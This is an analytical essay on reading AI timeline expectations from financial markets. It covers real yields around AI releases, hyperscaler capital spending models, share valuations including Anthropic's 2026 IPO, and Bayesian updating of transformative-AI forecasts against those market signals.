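The natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around AI releases. Three of the four declines are statistically significant, one at the 5 percent level and two only at the 10 percent level. Unrelated news is less likely to explain this total than the totals from the longer windows, because it covers so few days. Christensen and Rudebusch also corrected the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Andrews and Farboodi list seven weeks too late.

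Very short windows can miss a delayed reaction. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but Nvidia's shares didn't have the record one-day fall that commentators attributed to it until a week later. For closed models, yields fell in both the short and the long windows, so neither unrelated news nor slow reactions can easily explain the direction of the result.

Budget news explains only about a fifth of the rise, even though Christensen and Rudebusch used a generous list of 52 events, including elections, votes in Congress and official cost estimates. They also considered whether investors delayed their reactions to AI and budget news until the next Federal Reserve meeting. Before 2020, most of the long decline in interest rates came in the three days around each meeting. Since then, the natural rate has tended to fall around meetings while rising overall, so such delays can't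 explain the increase.

Most of the increase therefore remains unexplained. Natural rates have risen in many countries, so Christensen and Rudebusch suspect global causes. For example, Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds, or investors may want more compensation after the post-pandemic surge in inflation. The increase came mainly from 2021 through 2023, mostly before AI became a major topic for investors.

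### How yields can fall on AI news and still rise

Christensen and Rudebusch's average daily changes imply that the ten-year real yield fell by about 1.0 percentage points in total on the 75 trading days around AI releases between January 2020 and September 2025. It rose by about 2.6 points on the other 1,356 days, for a net rise of 1.6 points. AI news would have reduced that net rise if the falls lasted.

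The falls in yields may not have lasted. Andrews and Farboodi follow yields for only 30 trading days after a release, and a fall that reversed after three months would not affect the level of yields years later.

AI could also have raised yields on days without a model release. Investors learn what AI can do from model releases, but they learn how much companies will spend on it from earnings reports, bond sales and construction plans. If spending plans gradually push yields up and new models briefly push them down, a study of release dates will detect only the second effect. These studies are therefore good evidence that AI news did not raise yields when closed models came out, but weak evidence about AI's total effect on interest rates.

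### What raised yields in 2026

Christensen and Rudebusch's data end before the most recent rise. The real yield on new thirty-year bonds rose by half a percentage point between the February and August 2026 auctions. Enna attributes the year's increase mostly to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along with growing government and corporate borrowing. Others emphasize the Federal Reserve or hopes for growth.

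Monetary policy can explain much of a rise in two-year yields but little of a rise in thirty-year yields. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep real short-term rates 1 point higher for two years, the thirty-year yield should rise by about 2/30 of a point, or 0.07 points. Tighter policy could have a larger effect if it made investors demand a higher term premium. An inflation shock should also widen the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields, but Enna reports that this gap hardly changed.

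The same arithmetic limits the effect of borrowing for data centers. A construction boom that raised real rates for only five years would have to raise them by 3 points throughout to add half a point to the thirty-year yield. But companies can affect long-term yields more directly by selling long-term bonds. These compete with Treasury bonds for money from pension funds and insurers, so the government may have to offer a higher yield.

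Government deficits could affect long-term bonds in the same way, and they are expected to last much longer than a construction boom. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by a total of about 65 basis points in response to budget news between 2020 and 2025, more than twice the rise in the average estimate of the natural rate. The difference could be a higher term premium, though neither rise was statistically distinguishable from zero. Thirty-year yields also fell briefly, by about 9 basis points, when the Treasury announced the day before the August auction that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds.

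Faster expected growth is the explanation closest to Chow and colleagues' original argument. It would account for the half-point rise in yields from February to August only if investors had raised their probability of transformative AI within thirty years by at least 14 percentage points. That is possible, but the release studies don't support it, since yields had previously fallen when forecasters concluded that AI was progressing faster.

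### The sell-off of November 2026

A sudden fall in AI shares after the midterm elections of early November 2026 provided another way to distinguish between these explanations. Investors worried that governments would regulate AI more strictly and make data center permits harder to get. The economist Robin Brooks argued that if AI construction had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen along with the shares.

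Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the interest rate implied for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not. He concluded that long-term yields are high because investors doubt the government's finances. He also pointed out that corporate borrowing, relative to the rest of the economy, is still well below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is high by historical standards.

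Unlike tests based on model releases, this test uses a change in the prospects for AI construction, which makes it useful. But it covers a single week in which other news could have moved yields. The election could also have changed expectations about future deficits, the cause Brooks wants to separate from AI. On November 6, a government report showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 70,000. Strong employment tends to raise yields and could have hidden a fall caused by AI.

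Brooks doesn't give the size of the fall in AI shares, so we can't calculate how much yields should have moved. Borrowing to build data centers over the next few years should mainly affect interest rates over those years, and these did fall. Stable rates for 2036–2046 are some evidence that AI construction isn't what keeps distant rates high, but they don't show that it has no effect on nearer rates.

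The sell-off provides even less evidence about transformative AI. Stricter permits might delay data centers by several years without changing anyone's view of what AI will eventually do, so after that week the distant interest rate could still include an expectation of AI-driven growth in the 2040s.

### Borrowing to build and expecting to be rich

Data center construction and expected wealth can both raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues argue that households save less when they expect to be richer. In a construction boom, companies want to invest more and compete for the available savings, so rates can rise even if no household has changed its plans.

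The amount of investment helps show whether interest rates rose because households want to save less or because companies want to invest more. Suppose households save $100 billion and companies invest all of it. If households expect to be rich and want to save only $80 billion, rates rise until saving and investment are equal again, at perhaps $90 billion. If companies instead want to invest $120 billion, rates also rise, but investment might increase to $110 billion. So when rates and investment rise together, the cause is more likely to be companies' demand for money than households' reluctance to save. Government borrowing makes this harder to judge because it can raise rates while leaving less money for companies to invest.

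Christensen and Rudebusch report that saving rates and surveys of expected inflation don't clearly support any of the proposed explanations for the fall in yields around AI releases. A large drop in household saving would be better evidence for the original argument than any rise in yields alone, if wealth already gained and ordinary economic conditions could not explain the drop.

Heavy borrowing shows that someone expects AI to make money, but that expectation can be modest. A lender who finances a data center for ten years needs the tenant to keep paying rent, so the loan can be profitable even if AI becomes just an ordinary business tool. Such borrowing can also raise interest rates even if the data center later proves to be a bad investment.

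## Reading share valuations and AI investment

Shareholders keep whatever profit remains after lenders receive their fixed payments, so share prices should be a better guide than bond prices to the chance of extraordinary success. But several different changes can raise share prices.

### Why shares can be expensive

A share's price equals next year's dividend divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the steady dividend growth they expect. Small changes in expected growth can therefore change the price a great deal.

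In May 2026, shares in the S&P 500 cost about 94 times their yearly dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter. The table shows the price-to-dividend ratios that different growth rates would justify if investors required a return of 8 percent a year after inflation.

| Expected yearly growth of dividends | Price per $1 of dividends |
| --- | --- |
| 5.0% | $33 |
| 6.0% | $50 |
| 6.5% | $67 |
| 7.0% | $100 |
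| 7.5% | $200 |

Raising expected growth from 7 to 7.5 percent doubles a share's price, and lowering it to 6.5 percent cuts the price by a third. A half-point change in the opposite direction in the return investors require has the same effect. When share prices double, investors may therefore expect faster growth, or they may just have become more willing to hold shares.

Dividends can't grow by 7 percent a year forever in a slower-growing economy, because they would eventually exceed the economy's whole output. Either investors expect a long but limited period of fast growth, or they require an annual return well below 8 percent. If they require 5 percent, a price-to-dividend ratio of 94 implies dividend growth of only 3.9 percent a year.

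Profits can also rise without any economic growth. If they make up 10 percent of national income and AI shifts another 5 percent of national income from wages to profits, they rise by half. The stock market's total value also rises when private companies join it. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The listing added to the market's value without requiring anyone to change their view of AI.

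Finally, some buyers pay a high price only because they hope to sell at a higher one. Wang and Chen propose measuring this exuberance as the gap between a share's price and a model's estimate of its value. But an analyst whose growth forecast is half a percentage point too low could easily mistake a fair price for a bubble.

### What the spending implies

Companies also reveal their expectations by what they build. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most AI infrastructure:

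| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, $ billions | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The percentages are approximate because the companies spend some of the money abroad. The 2026 figures come mostly from the companies' forecasts, but the 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates from contracts and leases.

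Their argument is that managers would not spend so much unless they believed AI had become far more productive. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to the productivity of AI. They assume that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced this loss, so the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. If productivity then rises B-fold, they expand their equipment B-fold in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three:

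spending in 2024–2027 = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75 × B)

Total spending of $2,452 billion gives B = 2.69, which is the source of the 2.7-fold figure for the productivity boom. Much of that money has not yet been spent. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, B would be about 2.4.

The calculation measures what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Each company may also be building as though it will win most of the market, in which case the companies' plans can't all succeed. Applied to one company at a time, the method gives boom sizes from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. In a presentation of the paper, Wachter and Wachter add that allowing for how much of the spending comes late in the period would raise the overall figure to between 3.4 and 5.0. The figure would be lower if companies are partly building for breakthroughs that haven't happened yet.

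A 2.7-fold boom in a sector that produced only about 3 percent of output would add 5.4 percent to GDP by 2030, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. That would make AI a very successful technology, but well short of transformative.

The spending is also weak evidence of what companies expect in later decades. On the same assumption about wear, equipment bought in 2026 will have lost about three-quarters of its value by 2031, so even a company certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2040 would have little reason to buy chips for it now.

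### Where the larger numbers come from

The upper end of Wachter and Wachter's range, 58 points of added growth by 2030, requires two more booms of the same size. They assume a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years, starting with decisions made in 2028 and 2029:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Added to GDP by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
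| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will come. The average gain across the three scenarios is about 26 percent of GDP. If the yearly chance were 10 percent instead, the average would be 8.5 percent, and the investment data would fit just as well.

For the years after 2030 they take the probability from share prices. They add an assumed equity premium of 5 percent to a real bond yield of 2.7 percent and round the required return to 8 percent. At 94 times dividends, that implies dividend growth of about 7 percent a year. Each boom adds 169 percent to AI productivity, so the yearly chance p of a boom has to satisfy

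p × 1.69 = 0.07

which gives about 4 percent.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With an equity premium of 3 percent, it falls to 2.7 percent. The calculation also attributes all expected dividend growth to AI, although dividends grew before AI. Share buybacks also affect the estimate, because they make dividends per share grow faster than total payouts. If the premium is 3 percent, dividends would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, and companies buy back 1.5 percent of their shares each year, the same share prices imply a yearly chance of only 0.7 percent.

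Even if the chance of a boom is 4 percent each year, its date is very uncertain, with a 44 percent probability that none comes between 2030 and 2050.

In the model, precautionary saving offsets much of the effect of faster expected growth on interest rates, which is one reason bond yields might barely react to all this. With risk aversion of 3, the safe interest rate rises by 0.18 percentage points in the moderate scenario, and by about half a point in the singularity scenario or if AI eventually becomes the whole economy. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could take another 20 to 40 basis points off Treasury yields.

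The effect is small partly because Wachter and Wachter separate people's dislike of risk from their reluctance to shift spending between years. In the rate equation that Chow and colleagues used, γ measures both. With γ at 3, the same booms would raise rates in that equation by about 3.5 percentage points once AI was the whole economy. Calm bond yields are therefore compatible with an AI boom in Wachter and Wachter's model, but not in every reasonable model.

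### Shares as insurance

In that model everyone becomes richer in a boom, so AI shares pay most when investors have less need for extra money, and investors demand a higher return for holding them. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), the typical household instead loses from an AI breakthrough, because most of the gains go to founders and early investors, whose stakes ordinary people can't buy. Listed AI shares are the best protection available, so people pay extra for them.

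In the main example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household. Dividends on AI shares rise 3.2-fold, while dividends on other shares rise by 20 percent. The table shows the resulting share prices per dollar of dividends if there is no risk of extinction.

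| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 2.0 |

Most of the gap comes from the demand for insurance. If a breakthrough left the household's own consumption unchanged, AI shares would cost only about 1.2 times as much as other shares at a 1 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough, because their dividends grow faster. High AI share prices can therefore reflect fear of a breakthrough. The risk of extinction reduces the demand for insurance, since people can't use a payout if they don't survive. If a fifth of breakthroughs ended in extinction, the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.7.

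Chen gave AI agents an outline and a set of tests, and they produced most of the paper, including the model. The model's price ratios are far below the S&P 500's actual ratio of 94, so it can at best explain why AI shares cost more than others. The paper cites as evidence the Nasdaq index's rise of about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could also explain that. Wealthy people own most shares and depend less on wages than the household in the model does, which should weaken the motive to buy AI shares.

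The disagreement with Wachter and Wachter comes down to whether shareholders expect to be rich or poor after a breakthrough. Share prices alone can't settle it, because high expected profits and strong demand for insurance both make AI shares expensive.

### Optimism that pays for itself

High valuations can also help cause the boom they seem to predict. When investors value data centers at more than they cost to build, companies build more of them. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) asks what remains when investors' optimism fades.

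In his model, AI takes over workers' tasks and shifts income to the owners of capital, who save more. A large stock of AI equipment therefore generates enough saving to keep interest rates at the low level needed to sustain it. The economy can settle with either a little AI equipment or a lot. If it starts with a little, investors who price everything correctly will never finance the larger stock, but overoptimistic investors might.

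The optimism consists of a belief that capital will earn x percentage points more than it really does. As results disappoint, investors revise it:

x after t years = x at the start / (1 + h × t)

where h is how fast they learn. If they start with an error of 4 points and h is 0.25, the error is 2 points after four years and 1 point after twelve. If companies have installed enough equipment by the time the belief fades, share prices decline gradually and the equipment stays. If not, prices crash and the economy returns to where it began. Interest rates rise during the boom, and after a successful one they settle below their original level.

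Prices fall back in both cases, so a crash in AI shares would not show that the technology was worthless. A large AI industry in 2035 would not prove that today's investors had foreseen it either, because their money would have helped create it.

Caballero says his figures are illustrations, not estimates. They rest partly on the assumption that equipment loses 5 percent of its value a year, whereas Wachter and Wachter use 25 percent for AI equipment. After five years without replacement, 77 percent of the value would remain at his rate and 24 percent at theirs. The railways that Victorian shareholders paid for lasted for generations, but chips would need constant replacement after investors' optimism had faded, although buildings and power connections last longer.

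### Who keeps the money

Even a technology that transforms the economy makes its developers rich only if they keep part of what it creates. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell to justify the prices investors paid earlier in the year, $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. He looked for the level of sales in ten years' time at which

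company value = value today of ten years of cash flow + value today of all later cash flow

| | Demanding assumptions | Favorable assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return investors require | 15% | 10% |
| Share of sales left as cash by year ten | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI's sales in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Anthropic's sales in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Combined | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |

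OpenAI was selling about $24 billion a year in March, and Anthropic more than $47 billion in May. Under the demanding assumptions, OpenAI's sales would have to grow by 49 percent a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 41 percent, and about three-quarters of each company's value would still come from the years after that. Their combined sales at the end of the decade would be $2.79 trillion a year, equal to about 9 percent of current US GDP, and would come from customers all over the world. Investors could therefore accept these valuations without expecting transformative AI.

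They do have to expect that the companies can keep their prices from falling. On one cloud platform, customers' use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of that use at published prices rose by only about 15 percent. Rivals whose models anyone can download put further pressure on prices. Cloud companies also take a share of the revenue. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through their marketplaces, which charged about 16 percent of those sales.

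Companies other than AI developers may keep the gains from discoveries made with AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments to the biotechnology company Ginkgo, and the resulting process cut the cost of making one protein by 40 percent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has published terms that would give OpenAI a share of the proceeds. Peterson suggests that investors may be counting on royalties or ownership stakes in such products, but he can't tell to what extent. If AI companies don't secure these, their shareholders could be disappointed even if AI does an enormous amount of good.

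### Anthropic's flotation

Before November 2026, people outside Anthropic and its private backers had few ways to bet directly on the company. Its IPO on November 19 raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed just above $97 on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

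Anthropic's value rose by about a third between the offer and the first trade, from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the shares fell below $100 within minutes of that trade.

Under Peterson's demanding assumptions, a value of $1.5 trillion requires yearly sales of about $2.3 trillion in ten years, and $2 trillion requires about $3.1 trillion. The buyers at the opening may have expected the higher sales, but they would also have paid about a third more if they had expected the same sales and required a return of 13 percent instead of 15.

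Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of the company, and existing owners usually agree not to sell for some months after a company goes public. The buyers of that small fraction therefore set the price of every share, and they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than investors in general.

Tangermann notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Buyers could take the warning seriously and still plan for futures in which people survive. Tangermann also points to the company's $42 billion loss in 2025, but about $34 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge related to its financing.

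### Companies that AI might replace

In early February 2026, shares in software companies and publishers of legal and financial information fell sharply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Investors apparently feared that customers would use AI instead of these companies' products.

Falling share prices at companies that AI might displace are better evidence than high AI share prices that investors expect AI to replace existing products. A general drop in the return investors require could explain the high prices but not the falls, because it would raise all share prices. Enthusiasm for AI companies can also make their shares expensive without lowering anyone else's. In the earlier bubbles that Haddad and colleagues studied, competitors' share prices hardly moved, even when an innovation later hurt their profits.

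Share price reactions to AI announcements are not strong evidence of transformative AI. If a law firm replaces its old software with an AI tool at half the price, the firm gains what the software company loses, and the economy may grow only slightly. Investors can also overreact to a striking demonstration. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses event studies to examine how shares respond to announcements about what AI agents can do, and calls this work exploratory.

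The falls also don't show when investors expect the damage. Suppose a software company is expected to earn steady profits forever and investors require an 8 percent annual return. Its shares would fall by 30 percent if investors became certain that AI would wipe out those profits in about 16 years. They would fall just as far if investors saw a 65 percent chance of this in ten years, or a 44 percent chance in five. The company's bonds could help distinguish these cases, because a bond due in six years should lose value only if investors fear trouble by then.

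### What valuations can bound

Share prices can limit only the product of a scenario's probability and the profits shareholders would receive in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described data centers doing the work of a country of geniuses. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million additional skilled workers, who would produce $52 trillion a year.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together kept 10 percent of that as profit, the profit grew by 2 percent a year, and investors required an annual return of 15 percent. If the profits began in about six years, they would be worth about $20 trillion today. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and in October OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to press reports that Peterson cites. Together these values are 16 percent of $20 trillion. On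 these assumptions, investors gave Amodei's vision at most a 16 percent chance of arriving that soon, and less if the companies would also be valuable without it.

But if the companies kept only 2 percent of the gains, the same prices would be consistent with an 80 percent chance. Taxes, nationalization or cheap competing models could easily reduce their share that much. Investors may also expect to be so rich in that world that extra money would mean little to them, which would allow a higher probability at the same price.

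An analyst can use bonds of different maturities to compare one decade with another, but a share has no maturity date, and its price combines the expected profits of every future year. At a required return of 15 percent, profits of $1 trillion a year that start in five years are worth about as much today as profits of $2 trillion a year that start in ten. An investor who expects a moderately profitable AI industry soon can therefore value the shares the same as one who expects a far larger industry later.

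## Turning market readings into a change in AI timeline estimates

Even a perfect reading of what investors believe about AI would not settle what anyone else should believe, because investors can be wrong. How far a price should move an estimate depends on how often markets would show a signal if transformative AI were coming, and how often they would show the same signal if it weren't. The procedure has five steps:

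1. Write down the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a stated date, using evidence other than prices.
2. Write down what each price should look like if it will arrive by then, and if it won't.
3. Estimate how often markets would show the signal in each case.
4. Update the probability using actual prices.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable inputs.

For the second step, Chow and colleagues used their model to calculate how different beliefs would have changed the thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022:

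| What investors believe about transformative AI | Percentage points added to the yield |
| --- | --- |
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 |

In the model, transformative AI has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30 percent a year. Changing that probability has little effect on the predicted yield. With Cotra's dates, the yield rises only from 5.8 percent if there is no chance of extinction to 6.3 percent if extinction is certain.

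The last two rows assume that the yearly probability stays the same after the date shown. Under that assumption, a 50 percent chance by 2032 grows to about 88 percent by 2052. Someone who thinks that AI will transform the economy either within ten years or not for at least thirty should expect at most 2.3 extra points.

### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI is near. The analyst also thinks markets would signal a coming shift 40 percent of the time, and would give a false alarm 10 percent of the time when no shift was coming. In 100 such situations, a shift is coming in 50, and markets give no signal in 30 of those. In the other 50, they give no signal in 45. If the analyst sees no signal, the new probability is 30/(30 + 45), or 40 percent.

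If markets would show a coming shift 90 percent of the time, they would miss only 5 of the 50, and the probability would fall to 5/(5 + 45), or 10 percent. In general, if p is the starting probability, h is how often markets show a coming shift and f is the false-alarm rate, then after no signal

new probability = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Starting probability | After no signal, if markets show 40% of shifts | After no signal, if markets show 90% of shifts |
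| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 73% | 31% |

Two people who disagree about AI may therefore disagree less about AI than about markets. The historical cases are too few and too selected to give a value for h, but they suggest that it depends on how far away the event is. Markets sometimes moved one to three years before a shift, and there is little evidence that they see fifteen years ahead. The analyst should therefore update each period separately:

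| Arrival | Starting probability | Chance of no signal | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 3 years | 20% | 50% | 12% |
| In 3 to 15 years | 30% | 85% | 32% |
| Later or never | 50% | 90% | 56% |

If markets show no signal, the chance that transformative AI arrives within three years falls by about 40 percent. The chance that it arrives in the following twelve years rises slightly, because some of the lost probability moves to that period.

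### Yields that have risen for an unclear reason

When Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, the question was how to interpret the lack of a market signal that transformative AI was near. By late 2026 the thirty-year real yield had risen to about 3 percent, roughly 1.4 points higher than in May 2023, but government deficits, rather than expectations of transformative AI, could have caused the rise.

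Suppose a rise of this size would occur 40 percent of the time if transformative AI were near and 35 percent of the time if it weren't. An analyst who started with a 50 percent estimate would then move to 40/(40 + 35), or 53 percent. If the analyst thinks that AI tends to lower yields, as the studies of closed model releases suggest, the 40 percent figure might be 30 percent instead, and the estimate would fall to 46 percent. Because even the direction of the update is in doubt, the estimate should stay roughly where it was.

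If deficits and other ordinary causes would produce such a rise only 10 percent of the time, it would be much stronger evidence and would raise the estimate to 80 percent. Research into why yields rose is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a more precise measurement of the rise.

### Bonds and shares are not independent witnesses

A rise in the safe interest rate can lower share prices because it raises the return investors require on shares. An analyst who treats the higher rate and the resulting fall in share prices as separate evidence counts one event twice.

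The two markets can also stay calm for the same reason. In a comment on Chow and colleagues' essay, one reader argued that traders have no probability for transformative AI, so prices can't reflect one. Another reader thought a fair number of traders have considered the next five or ten years, but hardly any have considered the next thirty. If investors haven't thought about the question, a second calm market adds very little evidence to the first.

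Suppose investors would recognize an approaching transformation half the time. If they do, each price shows it 70 percent of the time, and if they don't, each price gives only its usual 10 percent of false alarms. Overall, each price still shows a coming shift 40 percent of the time, so one calm market lowers a 50 percent estimate to 40 percent, as before. Treating a second calm market as independent would lower it to 31 percent. But the chance that both stay calm before a transformation is

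0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.45

compared with 0.9² = 0.81 if no transformation is coming. The correct estimate is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.81), or 36 percent. With ten calm markets it is 33 percent, whereas treating all ten as independent would give less than 2 percent.

The same caution applies to company spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats capital investment as a useful signal because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. But high share prices make it easier to pay for data centers, so the spending partly repeats the evidence from share prices.

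### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the markets give dates decades apart. The table includes forecasts from Metaculus users in late October 2026 and from two panels surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The earliest date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10.

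| Forecasters | Forecast | What they know | What they stand to gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | No explicit date | Public news and company accounts | Money, usually within a few years |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system in November 2030 (range 2028–2036) | Public news | Standing on the site |
| AI experts | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Research, some of it unpublished | Professional standing |
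| Superforecasters | AGI in 2047, if it comes before 2100 | Public news, experience of forecasting | A reputation for accuracy |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Public reports and their own model | Attention to their call for a pause |
| AI company leaders | Often one to four years | Unreleased models | Investment, customers and staff |

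These dates refer to different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were predicting when AI would outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. They gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100, so their overall probability is about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

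Bond prices depend on when AI changes people's consumption, which could be long after it passes a test. Metaculus users expect world growth of about 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, far below the 30 percent in Chow and colleagues' model, and a 1 percent chance of extinction by then. If growth rose from about 3 percent now to 7.4 percent in late 2035 and stayed there, a thirty-year bond bought today would have 21 years left, so the rate equation with γ at 1 implies a yield about 3 points higher. With the weaker response that Chow and colleagues found across countries, the increase would be about 1.6 points, close to the actual rise since May 2023. Only 35 people answered the growth question, and the calculation treats their forecast as certain, but the forecast is not clearly inconsistent with bond prices.

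The experts' forecast is also hard to rule out. They gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040, which would add at most 1.4 points.

Recent results favor the forecasters who expected rapid progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Bond investors only needed to be right about the economy,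 so this record does not show that they underestimated AI's economic effects.

Specialists' forecasts can also change abruptly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had barely moved. Less than three months later they brought those dates forward sharply, mainly because of one report about one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 below 50 percent. He also argues that much of the evidence behind such revisions had been public for months, which suggests that forecasters, like markets, can be slow to absorb public news.

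*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones. Both people and AI systems get little practice on questions that take twenty years to resolve.

### Does private knowledge reach prices?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Lifland and colleagues to change their timeline estimates. On November 5, the day it was published, AP (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so investors lacked most of what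 they needed to check the conclusion.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which is roughly twice the fastest earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

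Bond investors hardly reacted to METR's report. AI shares fell that week, but according to Brooks's figures, the interest rate implied for 2036 to 2046 did not, and nothing suggests it rose much. This is a rough test because there was other news that week. Investors may have already known about the finding, doubted it, or seen no connection between faster research at one company and the economy of the 2040s.

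Less official routes are risky. OpenAI dismissed three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Nolan observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

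Some insiders may trade anyway. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse a Google engineer of using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket, a site for event contracts, by betting on what people were searching for. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he has asked the court to dismiss the charges. A bet of that size can move the price of a small contract but not the price of Treasury bonds.

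What AI lab staff know is also less relevant to bond investors than what the planners of the secret coups knew was to shareholders. A researcher who has used an unreleased model knows what it can do, perhaps months early, but has no special insight into how fast other companies will adopt it or who will keep the profits. Private knowledge is therefore most likely to affect the share prices of AI companies and their suppliers, for example through large chip orders, and least likely to affect the prices of thirty-year bonds.

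### Should people with short timelines trade on them?

Chow and colleagues challenge anyone who sincerely expects transformative AI soon to act on that belief by betting that real interest rates will rise or by borrowing. They mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds.

The simplest bet is to sell borrowed long-term bonds, or shares in a fund that holds them, and buy them back later at a lower price. A bond's duration measures how sensitive its price is to yields:

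percentage fall in price ≈ duration × rise in yield

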